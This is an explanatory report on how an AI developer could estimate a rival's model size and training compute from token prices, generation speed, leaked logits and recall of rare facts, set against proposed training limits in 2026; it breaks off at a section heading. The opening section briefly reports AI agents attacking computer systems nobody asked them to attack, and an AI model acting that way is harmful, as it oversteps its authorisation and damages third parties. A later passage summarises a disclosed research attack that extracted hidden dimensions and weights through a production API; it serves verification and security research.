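# Inferring a rival's training scale and capabilities from its released AI models

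## What a training limit restricts and what a released model shows

A training limit is an agreed ceiling on how far AI developers may go in training their models. Such an agreement holds only if each developer can tell whether the others are keeping to it. If two rival companies sign one but neither lets the other's staff into its data centres or records, each has to judge the other by what it sells. A company can still learn quite a lot by buying access to its rival's latest model as any customer can, noting the price, timing the answers, questioning the model and running tests on it. How much this reveals about the rival's compliance depends on what the agreement restricts, because some features of a training run show in the finished product and others barely do.

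### The calls for a limit in 2026

The idea gained ground in the autumn of 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would itself be bound by a slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so, not that training should halt.

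Amodei's plan has three steps, though he does not insist on the order. Each developer of the most capable models would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible given how hard it is to verify compliance. A training limit between companies would fall under the second step. Amodei gives no figure for the limits when describing that step, and he warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

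Figures followed at the end of November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined five principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. The numbers Parekh (2026) picked out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* are all lengths of time. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the company is delaying the pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period limits when work may start, but not its scale. It is also very hard to check from outside, because buyers of the next model cannot tell from it whether its maker waited the full 14 days.

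The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its signatories to less. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

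- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the people doing all this and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text creates no legal duty now but leaves room for later laws. None of the four layers sets a numerical limit on training. The outside auditor checks whether a company's own controls work, so a company could pass every audit while training at ten times the scale of its rivals. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of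 accelerating ambition*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Despite this enthusiasm for pacing, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that no one knows what the word means or how to implement it. Defining a training limit means choosing which quantity to cap and at what number, and the options make sense only in light of how developers build a model.

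### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During pretraining, developers feed the model text split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Pretraining a large model involves trillions of tokens. Pretraining loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

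Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that RL teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. Customers mostly get the model produced by RL. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also publish the pretrained version without RL, but companies that sell access to their best models generally do not release it.

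A model's size can mean its total parameters, which are all the numbers in the model, or its active parameters, which are the ones that any single token passes through. In the simplest design, the two counts are the same because every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters in total and use 400 billion of them on each token. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, while the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each token requires, both in training and when customers use the model.

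### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is easily confused with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A developer knows how many chips it used, how long they ran and how busy they were, so it can calculate its training compute by multiplying these figures by the chips' rated speed.

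There is a second route to the same total, which needs no chip records:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of pretraining tokens, counting a token each time it is used. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The rule omits some smaller items, notably the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another across a long passage, but it is close enough for ordinary pretraining.

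Suppose a developer pretrained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The pretraining compute is then C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This would take 10,000 A100 chips about a year at their full rated speed, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of that speed.

Very different models can share that total. A model with half the parameters (200 billion) trained on twice the tokens (80 trillion) also takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If an outsider knew that N was exactly 400 billion but could place D only between 10 and 80 trillion, the training compute could be anything from 2.4 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold range.

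6ND also doesn't cover RL. In that stage the model generates its own attempts, often many for each task, and the compute used depends on how many tokens it generates and how many of them the developer trains on. Estimating that compute requires another source for both counts.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators already classify AI models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence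 Act* (2025). A bill analysis from the California Legislature gives the same figure.

A company may train as far beyond either threshold as it likes, but it takes on duties when it crosses one. In the EU these include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. In California the developer has to publish a safety protocol and report critical incidents. Heim and Koessler defend this use of thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look from regulators. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

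A model's training compute total depends on which operations are counted, and the two laws count different ones. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and RL after the original run, Orrick notes. A recital of the AI Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because the later stages used so little compute. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to pretraining compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Even so, they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

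The example model's pretraining took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the Californian threshold. Adding 1 per cent for later training brings the total to 9.7 × 10^25, still under the threshold, but adding 14 per cent brings it to 1.09 × 10^26, which is over. Developers have relied much more on RL since 2024, so the larger addition is no longer unusual. If two companies agreed on a limit of 10^26 FLOP without clearly defining what counts towards it, each could sincerely accuse the other of a breach.

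### Four things a limit could restrict

An agreement between companies could limit a model's capability, pretraining loss, size or training compute. A buyer of the finished model can observe some of these much better than others.

Of the things a training limit might restrict, only capability can be measured directly from a released model. Anyone with access can give the model the same problems as its competitors and score the answers, without the developer's help. The score shows that the released model can do at least this much, but the developer may have a stronger unreleased version, which a limit on training would also cover.

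Models with similar pretraining loss can also differ in capability, so neither measure is a reliable stand-in for the other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL. A capability ceiling of 140 would have stopped o3, but any loss ceiling that let GPT-4o through would have let o3 through too.

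A released model reveals little about its pretraining loss. Measuring the loss requires the raw pretrained model, the probabilities it assigns to each token, and a text that was not in its training data. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed dataset drawn from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Rivals don't have that dataset and usually can't access the raw models either. OpenAI's chief scientist has nevertheless proposed common limits based partly on loss. Other companies would have to take OpenAI's numbers on trust or rely on someone who works there.

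Model size is visible indirectly. Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their best closed models, but the arithmetic needed to process each token is proportional to the number of active parameters, and it affects both the price and the speed of the answers. Total parameters are harder to infer this way, because the experts that a token skips take up memory but add no arithmetic. A limit on size would not restrict training compute. A company can hold N at 400 billion and double its training compute by going from 40 to 80 trillion tokens, and a rival that measured the model's size perfectly would not detect the increase.

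A ceiling on training compute closes that loophole, and companies can calculate before a run starts whether it would comply, whereas nobody can test the capability of a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler also count external verification among its merits, since a party such as the cloud provider renting out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. A competitor buying tokens has much less information. It has to estimate N from the product, find D from some other source because a finished model contains no record of how many tokens it was trained on, and then allow for RL. It also can't infer compute from capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The errors in N and D multiply, so if the estimate of N could be off by a factor of two and that of D by a factor of three, the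 estimate of pretraining compute could be off by a factor of six, even before accounting for RL.

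## Estimating model size from token prices and generation speed

A model's speed and price both depend on its number of active parameters, the N in 6ND. Neither is enough to determine that number, because the company running the model also decides how many chips to use, how many customers to serve at once and how much profit to take. But an outsider who knows the speed or the price can estimate roughly how large the model could be.

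### Why larger models are slower and cost more to run

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens at once. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch each active parameter from memory again before they can do the arithmetic, because the arithmetic units have no room to store the parameters.

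A chip serving a single user spends nearly all its time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates that this is 590 operations for every byte the chip can read from memory, which implies a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes a second. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte but needs only two operations.

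Providers avoid this waste by batching, or serving many users at once. The chips read each parameter once and use it for the next token of every conversation in the batch. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the gain on a 7-billion-parameter model running on four chips. It generated 175 tokens a second for one request and 7,380 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Each user's speed fell to 115 tokens a second, but the cost per token fell by a factor of 42. With answers of about 32,000 tokens, the gain was only 22.5-fold, because the chips must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation, called the KV cache, which grows with every token. Users can't share these reads as they share reads of the parameters.

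A mixture of experts complicates this. For a single user, the chips need to read only the experts that the current token passes through, but in a batch, different tokens need different experts. If a model picks 8 of 256 experts at random for each token, 64 tokens will together need about 87 per cent of the experts. Speed on a busy server therefore depends on a parameter count closer to the total than to the active count. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) accordingly uses total parameters in its formula for the minimum time per token.

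### The speed bound

Suppose a rival's model generates 100 tokens a second for each user and runs on a server with eight H100s. Together the chips read 8 × 3.35 = 26.8 terabytes a second, which leaves at most 268 gigabytes for each token. If the developer stores every parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, the model can have no more than 268 billion active parameters. In general:

N ≤ W / (b × v)

Here W is the combined memory bandwidth of the chips, b is the bytes per parameter, and v is the tokens per second that one user receives. Batching does not loosen the bound, because every user in the batch waits while the chips read the same parameters from memory.

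An outsider can measure v but has to guess everything else. Changing one guess at a time, with the speed still at 100 tokens a second, moves the bound like this:

| Assumption changed | Largest possible number of active parameters |
|---|---|
| None (eight H100s, 8-bit parameters) | 268 billion |
| 4-bit parameters | 536 billion |
| Eight newer chips that read 8 terabytes a second each | 640 billion |
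| Speculative decoding that yields three tokens per reading | 804 billion |
| 32 H100s | 1.07 trillion |
| Chips that achieve half their rated bandwidth | 134 billion |

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. The average number depends on how predictable the text is, and three is an illustrative value. Using 4-bit parameters, 32 H100s and three tokens per reading would together multiply the original bound by 24, making a speed of 100 tokens a second compatible with 6.4 trillion active parameters.

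The last row shifts the estimate in the opposite direction, and some loss of this kind is certain. *Inference Arithmetic* cites benchmarks in which real systems reached 20 to 50 per cent of their theoretical peak throughput.

Adding chips speeds up generation less and less, because the chips have to exchange results several times for each token. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) modelled this at Nvidia for Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that uses all its 405 billion parameters on every token. With chips that read 4 terabytes a second, the model's top speed for one user was 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so 16 times as many chips made it nine times as fast. An outsider's estimate of the maximum model size is therefore reliable only if it assumes enough hardware. Someone who saw 776 tokens a second and assumed eight chips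 would conclude that the model had at most 41 billion parameters, a tenth of the true number.

In their model, the chips also read all the parameters of a mixture of experts for each token. The predicted speed for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, is therefore 196 tokens a second on 32 chips. That is slower than Llama on the same chips, even though DeepSeek V3 has less than a tenth as many active parameters.

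Google's PaLM models can be used to check this bound because their sizes and hardware are known. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) ran the 540-billion-parameter version at 8 bits per parameter on 64 chips, each able to read 1.2 terabytes a second, and generated a token every 28.5 milliseconds. The chips could have read 2.2 trillion parameters in that time, so the bound holds but is four times the true size. For the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, the same calculation gives a bound 3.5 times the true size.

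Pope and colleagues also compared PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each running at its fastest, and estimated that the time per token rises roughly with the square root of size. Engineers can spread a larger model over more chips before communication between the chips slows it down, which partly offsets the extra time spent reading its parameters from memory. By this rule, a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Using the rule to estimate size from speed magnifies errors. If something other than size has doubled the speed, the estimate will be a quarter of the true size.

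Factors other than model size also affect generation speed. In *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues timed commercial models of known size in late 2022. They sent requests of different lengths and calculated how much time each extra output token added. Heavy load could double the time a provider took, and AI21 Labs' 17-billion-parameter model was often slower than the company's 178-billion-parameter model. The researchers could remove most of the effect of load by repeating each request and keeping the fastest time, but not the effect of better hardware or software, which made OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model look more efficient than it was.

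Developers now sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic's *Fast mode* delivers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same Claude model, at a higher price. *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, says the mode gives each request more compute and is "not a different model and not a smaller one". Under the square-root rule, a 2.5-fold speed difference would wrongly suggest a sixfold difference in size. A company that wanted a large model to look small could run it in fast mode for every customer and absorb the extra cost.

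### Why price is a loose guide to size

Running a model in smaller batches makes it faster but raises the cost per token, so an outsider learns more from price and speed together than from either alone. A fast, expensive model might be a large one running in small batches, but a model that is both fast and cheap is probably small. Pope and colleagues found that PaLM's cost per token was lowest in batches of more than about 512, where it was proportional to the number of parameters.

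Customers see only the price of tokens, which can differ from the provider's cost. The best evidence on the gap comes from open-weight models, because several companies sell access to the same one. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared providers around the start of 2025 and found that prices for an identical model often differed tenfold or more. A million tokens from Llama 3.1 70B cost $0.20 at the cheapest provider, about $0.70 at the median one and $2.90 at the most expensive. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the range was $0.90 to $9.50. MIRI found the spread "deeply confusing", though some of it may come from differences in speed and reliability, or from customers who stay with the cloud company they already use.

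Price tracked size much more closely within a single provider, or among the lowest prices on the market. At the low-cost provider Deep Infra, size accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in price. For the cheapest offers, MIRI fitted a line of $0.03 per million tokens plus about $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. If competition has pushed those offers down to cost, the line gives the largest model a company could sell at a given price without losing money. The actual model could be much smaller, since a developer whose model has no direct competitor can charge far more than it costs to run.

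It is hard to establish how far token prices exceed running costs. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that running the models they timed cost as little as a tenth of the prices charged, excluding training costs. MIRI estimated the markup on the original GPT-4 at 2, 4.5 or 18 times cost, depending on which providers' prices it used as the baseline. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes size estimates for many models, uses price as only one of several inputs because some developers sell close to cost and others take a large profit.

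By contrast, a company that sells below cost to win customers may have a larger model than its price suggests. Companies also watch their rivals' prices. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their predecessors also matched, at $10 and $50. The companies were probably setting prices in response to each other, rather than building models of the same size twice in a row.

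A mixture of experts loosens the relation further, because different parts of the service depend on different parameter counts. Processing a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, so its cost follows active parameters. Generating the answer is limited by memory, so its cost depends more on total parameters and the length of the conversation. Prices for four open-weight models at one provider, Fireworks, which *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) recorded in June 2025, follow neither count:

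| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 235 billion | $0.22 | $0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 671 billion | $3.00 | $8.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $3.00 | $3.00 |

DeepSeek-R1 has 1.7 times the active parameters of the Qwen model and 2.9 times the total, yet its input price was almost 14 times as high. MIRI compared the prices of five mixture-of-experts models with those of ordinary models. Three cost about as much as an ordinary model between their active and total sizes, and the other two cost more than would be expected of an ordinary model of their total size.

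### Estimates for GPT-4o, Claude and later models

The best-known estimates from speed and price come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI in December 2024. Erdil argued that the leading models had shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion total parameters, a figure OpenAI had not published. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

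Erdil then used an internal Epoch model to calculate how fast and cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia H200 chips costing $3 an hour. To match GPT-4o's speed and leave OpenAI a plausible profit, a version had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil estimated that a company with a very well optimised system might just break even selling the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He assumed that Anthropic was making a good profit, so Sonnet had to be significantly smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also kept most of its speed on prompts of 100,000 tokens. He estimated that it had about 400 billion parameters.

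A margin of error of a factor of two looks optimistic for either estimate. Both scale with GPT-4's rumoured size, and both depend on a guess about profit. The range of speeds Erdil gave for GPT-4o is enough to change the result by more than a factor of two. Under the square-root rule, 100 tokens a second would make GPT-4o about 3.3 times smaller than GPT-4 Turbo, while 150 would make it 7.4 times smaller. MIRI's line, drawn from prices at almost the same time, allowed up to 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are ten and seven times Erdil's figures, but the two results are compatible because MIRI's are maximums and MIRI expected the true sizes to be lower.

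Estimates made in 2026 from price alone are much less credible. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, presented by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti in June 2026, used a database of about 276 models and fitted a curve to the input prices of those with known sizes. Price rose with size, but the curve accounted for only 46 per cent of the variation, and between 45 and 58 per cent when each year was fitted separately. The paper then used the yearly curves to estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices.

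Because price rose more slowly than size, a small difference in price produces a large difference in estimated size. The estimates published by Premoli and colleagues imply that doubling the price quadruples the size on the 2026 curve and multiplies it by about eight on the 2025 curve. Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens, has an estimated 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion. GPT-5.2 cost only $1.75 but has a higher estimate, 74 trillion, because its December 2025 release put it on the steeper 2025 curve. The estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21, is about 145,000 trillion. Premoli and colleagues call that last estimate "likely inaccurate" and conclude that their method works only within the range of prices they had data for.

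The figure for Opus 4.6 is also hard to believe. At 8 bits each, 46 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 575 H100s. MIRI's line gives a maximum of just under 5 trillion at the same price. Cheaper chips since early 2025 would raise that maximum, and a mixture of experts could have more parameters in total, but a tenfold gap between two methods that start from the same price list casts doubt on both. Opus 4.6 also came in a fast mode at $30 per million input tokens, six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. On the 2026 curve, that price makes the same model look 36 times larger. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the faster option for GPT-5.6 Sol only doubles the price, so there is no standard premium to correct for.

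### What price and speed can rule out

Generation speed and token price both set a maximum on a model's size. A fast model must be small enough for its chips to read in time, and a model sold at a low price for long must be small enough to run for that price, unless the company is willing to lose money. Neither sets a minimum, because a company can run a small model slowly and charge whatever customers will pay. A high speed or low price can therefore make it less likely that a model exceeds a size limit, but proving that it does requires evidence of a minimum size, which speed and price can't provide.

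How close the maximum is to the true size depends mostly on how much the outsider knows about the rival's hardware. In the PaLM check, where the hardware was fully known, the maximum was about four times the true size. Without that knowledge, three ordinary engineering choices changed the maximum in the worked example by a factor of 24. If the true size were near the middle of that range, a best estimate could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. Using speed and price together can reduce this error, though probably not much below Erdil's factor of two. They constrain the number of active parameters even less if the model is a mixture of experts, because an outsider usually doesn't know what share of the total is active.

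Comparing two models from the same company is more reliable, as long as the company sells them at the same time and runs them on the same hardware, because much of the uncertainty about margins and engineering cancels out. This advantage fades across generations. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, welcomed a price far below that of the previous Opus, but the cut could have come from a smaller model, better chips or a thinner margin.

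Price and speed can at best indicate the size of the model on sale. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, whose size can't be estimated this way. A company can also change a model's price and speed by adding chips or accepting a loss. It has much less control over how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall, so the model's answers are a more promising source of evidence for its minimum size.

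## Estimating model size by querying the model

Querying a closed model can yield two kinds of evidence about its size: the text it generates, which shows how much it has memorised, and the probabilities that some companies used to return with that text. In 2024, two research teams used these probabilities to measure one feature of OpenAI's models exactly. OpenAI and Google have since restricted access to the probabilities, so the newer methods rely on how much the model has memorised.

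### Probabilities that revealed a model's width

To produce a token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model calculates all their scores from a much shorter list of numbers, usually a few thousand. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last step is a multiplication:

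z = Wh

Here h is the short list, z is the long list of scores, and W is a fixed table of parameters with one row for each token and one column for each number in h. Every z is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns. If the width were two and the vocabulary had three tokens, each output would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Any two outputs pointing in different directions could be combined to produce all the others. An outsider can find a real model's width by collecting outputs for many prompts and counting how many it takes before each new one is a combination of the earlier ones.

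Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models. For Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests, was harder because it returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used this to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, subtracted the bonus, and repeated the process until they had every token's score.

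They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both figures. Extracting all of W for both models cost less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same leak at about the same time (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). Their count for GPT-3.5 Turbo was around 4,600, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would have inflated the count.

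A model's parameter count depends on its number of layers and experts as well as its width. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide as LLaMA 7B but has about nine times as many parameters. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters. They added that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts.

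OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A developer could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues added meaningless columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

### Rare facts as a measure of size

Memorised facts take up parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of how much a model can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. If a museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, storing its opening year takes about 9 bits, or between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the year can't be deduced from the other facts the model has stored.

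Counting only the facts a model recalls correctly gives a minimum size too low to be useful. A model that correctly answered 1,400 questions about obscure facts would need only about 6,300 parameters to store the answers. The questions are still informative as a sample, because a model that knows when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded probably knows many equally obscure facts that weren't tested. To estimate a model's full size from its answers, Li compared closed models with open ones whose sizes are public.

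The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Most come from the database Wikidata, from records of computer science researchers, or from GPT-5. Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if a 235-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 32-billion-parameter model did not. One question in the first tier is what the capital of Norway is. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models answered correctly, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

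In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal nothing and a wrong answer minus one. Li averaged the points within each tier, averaged the seven tiers, and fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(N)

A is the average score and N is the total number of parameters in billions. The R² was 0.917, meaning that size accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in scores. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate for a closed model:

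N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.712 when it answered without reasoning first, which gives an estimate of N ≈ 8.8 trillion. With reasoning, the estimate was 9.7 trillion. The score rises by only 14.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, so each extra point raises the estimate by about 17 per cent.

### How scoring choices changed the estimates

Two outside researchers reran the code and found two serious problems, both of which Li addresses in a revised version. The first was that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's text. Small models often guess wrongly on hard questions, so their scores in the upper tiers should have been below zero. Raising those scores to zero increased the small models' averages and flattened the line, so a given lead over the small models corresponded to a much larger size.

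The second problem was the questions. The researchers flagged 131 of them, or 9.4 per cent, as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that at least two established researchers shared. Correcting both problems lowered the R² to 0.815 and widened the 90 per cent prediction range from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. The estimates for the largest closed models fell most. In trillions of parameters:

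| Model | True size | First version | After the outside corrections | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The researchers did not claim that GPT-5.5 really has 1.5 trillion parameters. They took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices. The paper's author agreed, and replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 under every combination of three such choices: the penalty for a wrong answer, the treatment of negative tier scores, and the open models used to fit the line. The estimates are again in trillions, with the R² of each fit in brackets:

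| Penalty | Negative tier scores | All open models | Mixtures of experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None occur | 7.6 (0.908) | 10.4 (0.673) |
| 0.5 | Raised to zero | 8.3 (0.920) | 8.4 (0.777) |
| 0.5 | Kept | 3.1 (0.878) | 4.2 (0.826) |
| 1 | Raised to zero | 8.8 (0.917) | 7.8 (0.792) |
| 1 | Kept | 1.9 (0.784) | 2.6 (0.802) |

Even with the best-fitting settings, the estimate depends on which open models are used to fit the line. It is 8.3 trillion parameters with all of them and 4.2 trillion with only mixtures of experts, which most leading closed models probably are. The author conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate closed models' sizes, and that a range would have been more honest than a single number.

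In the revised version, Li dropped the penalty, removed 89 faulty questions and refitted the line to 93 models, which gave an R² of 0.910. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Scoring without a penalty had given 7.6 trillion in the earlier list, so the estimate changed even under the same scoring rule.

When Li left out each of 93 open models in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86 per cent within a factor of three. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the 93 exclude some models that refused unusually often or had lost knowledge in later training. A rival can count a closed model's refusals, but it can't tell what the model knew before later training. Among all the open models tested, some errors were much larger. DeepSeek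 V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, was estimated at 1.5 trillion, and Hermes 3 405B at 22 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, was estimated at 2.2 trillion when it reasoned before answering and 181 billion when it didn't.

The general findings replicated better than the individual estimates. In both the original study and the replication, larger models consistently recalled more facts, and newer open models recalled no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. The second result means that old reference models remain usable, whereas on a reasoning test they would go out of date.

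Total parameters also remained a better predictor of recall than active parameters. In the revised version, total parameters had an R² of 0.67 among mixture-of-experts models, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. The outside researchers noted that the practical difference is smaller than these R² values suggest. In the first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

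An estimate of a model's total parameters is hard to use for checking a limit on training compute, because the N in 6ND is the number of parameters active on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters on each token, while a model in Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 series uses 47 billion of 300 billion. A closed model known to have 2 trillion parameters could therefore have 86 billion active parameters at the first ratio or 313 billion at the second.

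### Famous texts and minimum sizes

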